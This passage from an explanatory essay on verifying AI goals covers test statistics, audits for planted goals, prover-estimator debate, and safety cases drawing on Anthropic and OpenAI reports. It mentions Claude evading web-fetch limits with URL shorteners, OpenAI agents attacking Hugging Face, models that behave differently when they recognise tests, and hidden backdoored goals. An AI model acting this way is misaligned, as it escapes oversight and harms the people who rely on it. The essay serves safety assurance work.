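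Delgrange describes a form of this idea, called safe policy improvement, for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent keeps every world model that is plausible given its data, and accepts a new policy only if it is certifiably an improvement under all of them. Suppose three models of a warehouse fit the data. The current policy delivers 90%, 88% and 86% of packages on time in the three models, and a new policy delivers 95%, 93% and 84%. The agent rejects the new policy because it does worse in the third model. The existing methods guarantee only performance, not motives, and Delgrange says that they need extensive data and don't scale to general environments.

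For a property about goals, the developer would need a new proof after each update, and nobody can yet produce even the first one. It might be easier to prove that an update leaves the goal unchanged than to prove what the goal is, because the developer could check that the update didn't alter the parameters that encode the goal. But that check won't work if the goal is spread through parameters that the update does alter.

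### Restricting the updates

The third remedy is to allow only updates from a class that provably preserves the property. The developer then doesn't need a new proof for each update, but gives up every improvement outside the class. For instance, the earlier network with one parameter, $\theta$, waits for approval 99.3% of the time when $\theta = 5$. If an update can change $\theta$ by at most 1, the network will still wait at least 98.2% of the time. But ten such updates could bring $\theta$ down to −5, and the network would then wait less than 1% of the time. The developer therefore has to limit the total change since certification, and updates will eventually reach that limit.

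This protects how often the system waits, but not its reason for waiting. To protect a goal, a developer would need to know which changes to a network's parameters leave the goal unchanged. The insecure-code experiments rule out some obvious candidates, such as training on a single technical subject.

Restricting updates is more promising for systems that store their goals explicitly. The developer of a BDI agent could let it learn new beliefs while forbidding changes to its goals and to the rules that use them. If the rules block every plan that the agent believes will harm somebody, they will still do so whatever it learns. But what it learns might lead it to stop believing that a harmful plan is harmful, and it could then carry out that plan without breaking the rules.

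## How to judge a claim that an AI's goals are safe

People who buy or regulate an AI system will rarely read the proof behind it. They will read a sentence, such as "this system is verified safe", and have to work out how much it establishes. They can ask these questions, in this order:

1. What exactly is the property?
2. Which object has it: the network alone, or the network with its filters, tools and memory?
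3. Over which inputs does it hold?
4. In which model of the world?
5. Under which further assumptions?
6. What argument leads from the property to a conclusion about the system's goals?

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* has a similar list for developers' public statements, which also covers what decision depends on the claim. It separates the quality of the documentation from confidence in the evidence, since a company can clearly document evidence that nobody else can see.

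### Three sample claims

| | "Outputs never contain a forbidden string" | "The risk of harm is below $10^{-6}$ in the model" | "The system is aligned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Exact | Exact once somebody defines harm and the period | Missing |
| Object | The network with its output filter | The system's policy | Unclear |
| Inputs | All | Those the world model can produce | Not stated |
| World model | None needed | Has to come with the claim | Not stated |
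| Further assumptions | All output passes through the filter | The world model fits reality | Not stated |
| Step to goals | None | None | The claim is already about goals |

The claim about strings is the easiest to prove. Suppose the string is a password, and a verified filter blocks any message that contains it. The claim then holds for every network and prompt. But the assistant could still leak the password by writing it backwards or splitting it across two messages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar workarounds in a real system, where Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found that these and similar cases had minimal real-world impact.

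The claim about risk must state the period it covers, because a risk of $10^{-6}$ per task is very different from the same risk per year. It also leaves out the chance that the world model is wrong. If reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model omits something important, and that the risk of harm would then be 1%, this adds $0.001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}$ to the total, ten times the certified $10^{-6}$. Proving a limit of $10^{-9}$ instead would only reduce the total from about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$.

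The claim "the system is aligned" is about goals, but a verifier couldn't begin to check it. A developer might replace it with "in 10,000 simulated office tasks, version 3.2 of the assistant never told a customer anything that its own records contradicted". Other people could check this much narrower claim, but it covers only the assistant's conduct in a simulation, and they would still need a reason to think that this conduct reflects its goals.

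### What a clean test record shows

Developers who have no proof usually offer tests. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

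$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Trials without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate. It takes 300 of them to put the limit at about 1%, and 3 million to put it at $10^{-6}$. A system that fails at a rate of $10^{-6}$ would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, there would have been less than a 5% chance of a clean record. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely failures seemed beforehand.

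A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would need 4.7 million trials to get back to $10^{-6}$. Most developers would fix the fault instead, but the result would be a different system, so they would have to restart the count. Testing many versions also weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions, each with a true failure rate of one in a million. Each version has a 5% chance of passing 3 million trials without a failure, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. A reader should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one passed.

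The rule assumes that the trials are independent draws from the situations the system will meet in use, and that the system behaves the same way in trials as in use. Developers can easily break the first assumption. If they produce 3 million prompts by rewording 3,000 originals, and the system treats all versions of a prompt alike, they have only 3,000 independent trials and a limit of 1 in 1,000.

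The tests may also have the wrong mix of situations. If no situation is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times the rate in the tests. With $k = 10$, a limit of $10^{-6}$ takes 30 million clean trials. If a situation never comes up in the tests, no value of $k$ is large enough, and the clean trials put no limit on how often the system fails there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. Some users also look for failures, and a prompt that would come up by chance once in a billion uses can come up every day after somebody posts it online. A system that recognises tests may also behave differently outside them.

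### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

Evidence from inside a network might reveal a goal that tests miss, but people need to know how reliably auditors can find such goals. A developer can measure this by training models to pursue secret goals and asking auditors who don't know the goals to find them. The developer can also vary the auditors' access, letting some only chat with the model while others can also examine its parameters or search its training data.

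Suppose auditors find nine out of ten planted goals and never raise a false alarm. They then examine a new model, which the developer thinks has a 10% chance of having a harmful hidden goal, and find nothing. The chance that it has one falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

That is a worthwhile improvement, but the probability is still far above $10^{-6}$. To lower it from 10% to $10^{-6}$, the auditors could miss only about 9 goals in a million. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating that miss rate would require them to audit more than 300,000 models with planted goals without a miss.

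Planted goals would also have to resemble the ones that training produces by accident. They may be easier to find than accidental goals, because planting a goal usually requires writing examples of it, which an auditor can look for in the training data. They may also be harder to find, if they are as well hidden as Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors.

An audit is more convincing when it finds something. If auditors can name a goal, use it to predict what the model will do in new situations, and change the model's behaviour by altering the part of the network they identified, they have good evidence that the model has that goal. If they find no harmful goal, that supports a certificate only to the extent that they would have found one if it existed.

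### A theorem about training by debate

Theorems about a training method are another kind of evidence. One of the best developed is about debate, a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI gives an answer, and another tries to show that it is wrong. For example, one writes a long piece of code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute until the human judge only has to check which version of a library is installed.

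Earlier versions of debate had a serious weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. So he knows that one of Alice's claims is false but can't tell which, and he loses if he challenges the wrong one.

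*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets on whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked until they reach something a person can judge. If she is right about the direction, she earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error. She also earns more at the start if Bob thinks her original answer is probable.

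In the example, Bob can give each range a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so whichever range she picks, Bob's figure is probably off by only 0.001, and she earns almost nothing.

The main result about training rests on several assumptions:

- Provability: some strategy available to Alice correctly answers the question and every subclaim.
- Stability: if each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong.
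- The human's judgements at the end are correct.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice does about as well as she can, given that Bob will respond to her strategy.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, $\rho$ is 4. For an argument with 20 steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 20, because any one error makes the argument fail and the errors may never occur together. The method therefore suits conclusions with plenty of overlapping evidence better than long chains of deduction.

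Let $d$ be the number of levels in the argument. If provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, then Alice answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 1\%$, $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, if each condition fails on at most about 2.4 questions in a million, she is right more than 95% of the time. The amount of computation Bob needs also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

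If Alice has no stable argument, the method errs towards rejecting her claim, even if it is true. Bob can still counter a false argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could tell from Alice's average score whether training had worked. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, and three of the authors found and fixed it. A reader of a certificate should therefore also ask whether a proof checker has confirmed the theorem.

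The theorem concerns correct answers to questions like those in training. Alice could give the same answers whether she values truth or points, and the theorem doesn't cover what she would do in either case when nobody is scoring her. People could also hold a debate about whether some other network has a benign goal. This might help them judge a mass of technical evidence, but somebody would first have to turn the question into one with a definite answer, and the debaters would need to know the answers to its parts.

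### Safety cases

Since none of this evidence is sufficient alone, developers have started to combine it in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

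*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. In the accounts department, the claim might be that the assistant can't email a customer's address to an outsider. The evidence is the proof about the gateway, and the argument is that every email leaves through the gateway. If the assistant can also post on a website, the proof is still valid but the argument fails.

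Lee and colleagues count formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as test results, expert opinion and records from actual use. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers build to a specification and can often deduce much of the safety case from it. Lee and colleagues explain that this works less well for AI, because people discover what a model can do after training it, often have no agreed right answers to test it against, and may depend on a supplier who changes the model without telling them.

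OpenAI adopted the idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. According to The Indian Express' summary of the guidelines, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own containment to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor runs with a system that can pause them automatically. They should also track whether models recognise tests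 and set thresholds for blocking a run. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

These measures are sensible, but most of them aim to catch or contain bad behaviour. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explains that it relies heavily on security and isolation during research because it can't yet "fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It also expects alignment to matter more as models gain broader access. OpenAI will therefore have to rely more on its claims about models' dispositions in deployment than it does in the laboratory.

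### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic has published the more detailed argument about a model's dispositions. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February include the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which is close to the claim that a certifier of goals would want to make. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a longer argument with eight main claims. The third is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Four further claims support it:

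| Source of evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Several moderate pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion, but how much stronger depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each piece alone would divide the odds of misalignment by 4, four independent pieces would divide them by 256. But if all four relied on one mistaken assumption, such as that the models can't recognise tests, they might together provide very little evidence. One limitation Anthropic lists for the argument is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

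The fourth main claim is about misalignment that appears only in some contexts. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from it is low, not that it is very unlikely. That distinction seems right, since a model that behaves well in some contexts and badly in others is the hardest kind for testers to rule out.

Anthropic has already had to revise its conclusions. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described an earlier model's alignment risk as very low. On 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk to "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low.

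A safety case can also fail by leaving something out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's February assessment omitted the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its rating of February's risk from very low to low, although it thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. Checking every step of the original argument wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the argument didn't cover those platforms.

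Outside reviewers may notice such omissions. Anthropic published an internal review and an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for its 2025 pilot report on misalignment risk (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). Somebody also has to keep the argument up to date. Dykstra includes assigned responsibility, visible unknowns and maintenance over time among the conditions for relying on a system that people only partly understand. A certificate should therefore state who will withdraw it and what discovery would make them do so.

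### Where a proof fits

A safety case for the accounts assistant might use these premises:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Emails go only to approved colleagues | Formal proof |
| Payments to unapproved accounts total at most £5,000 a day | Formal proof |
| The running software and hardware match the proofs' assumptions | Inspection and monitoring |
| Somebody notices missing money, and stops further payments, within a week | The company's accounting records |
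| The assistant rarely invents facts in ordinary work | Tests |
| It behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it | Experiments and evidence from inside the network |
| It will behave well in situations unlike any it has met | Extrapolation from the other evidence |

If the assistant can't trick the managers into approving an account, the second, third and fourth premises imply that the loss will be at most £35,000, even if the assistant is trying to steal as much as it can. This part of the case doesn't depend on any premise about the assistant's goals.

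The last three premises are about dispositions, and the evidence for them is empirical, though formal work can contribute. For example, a compact proof might confirm what part of the network calculates, but auditors would still need experiments to find out what the numbers represent. The payment limit would not stop the assistant from blaming a colleague for missing money and costing them their job, so the case that it won't do this depends on those three premises.
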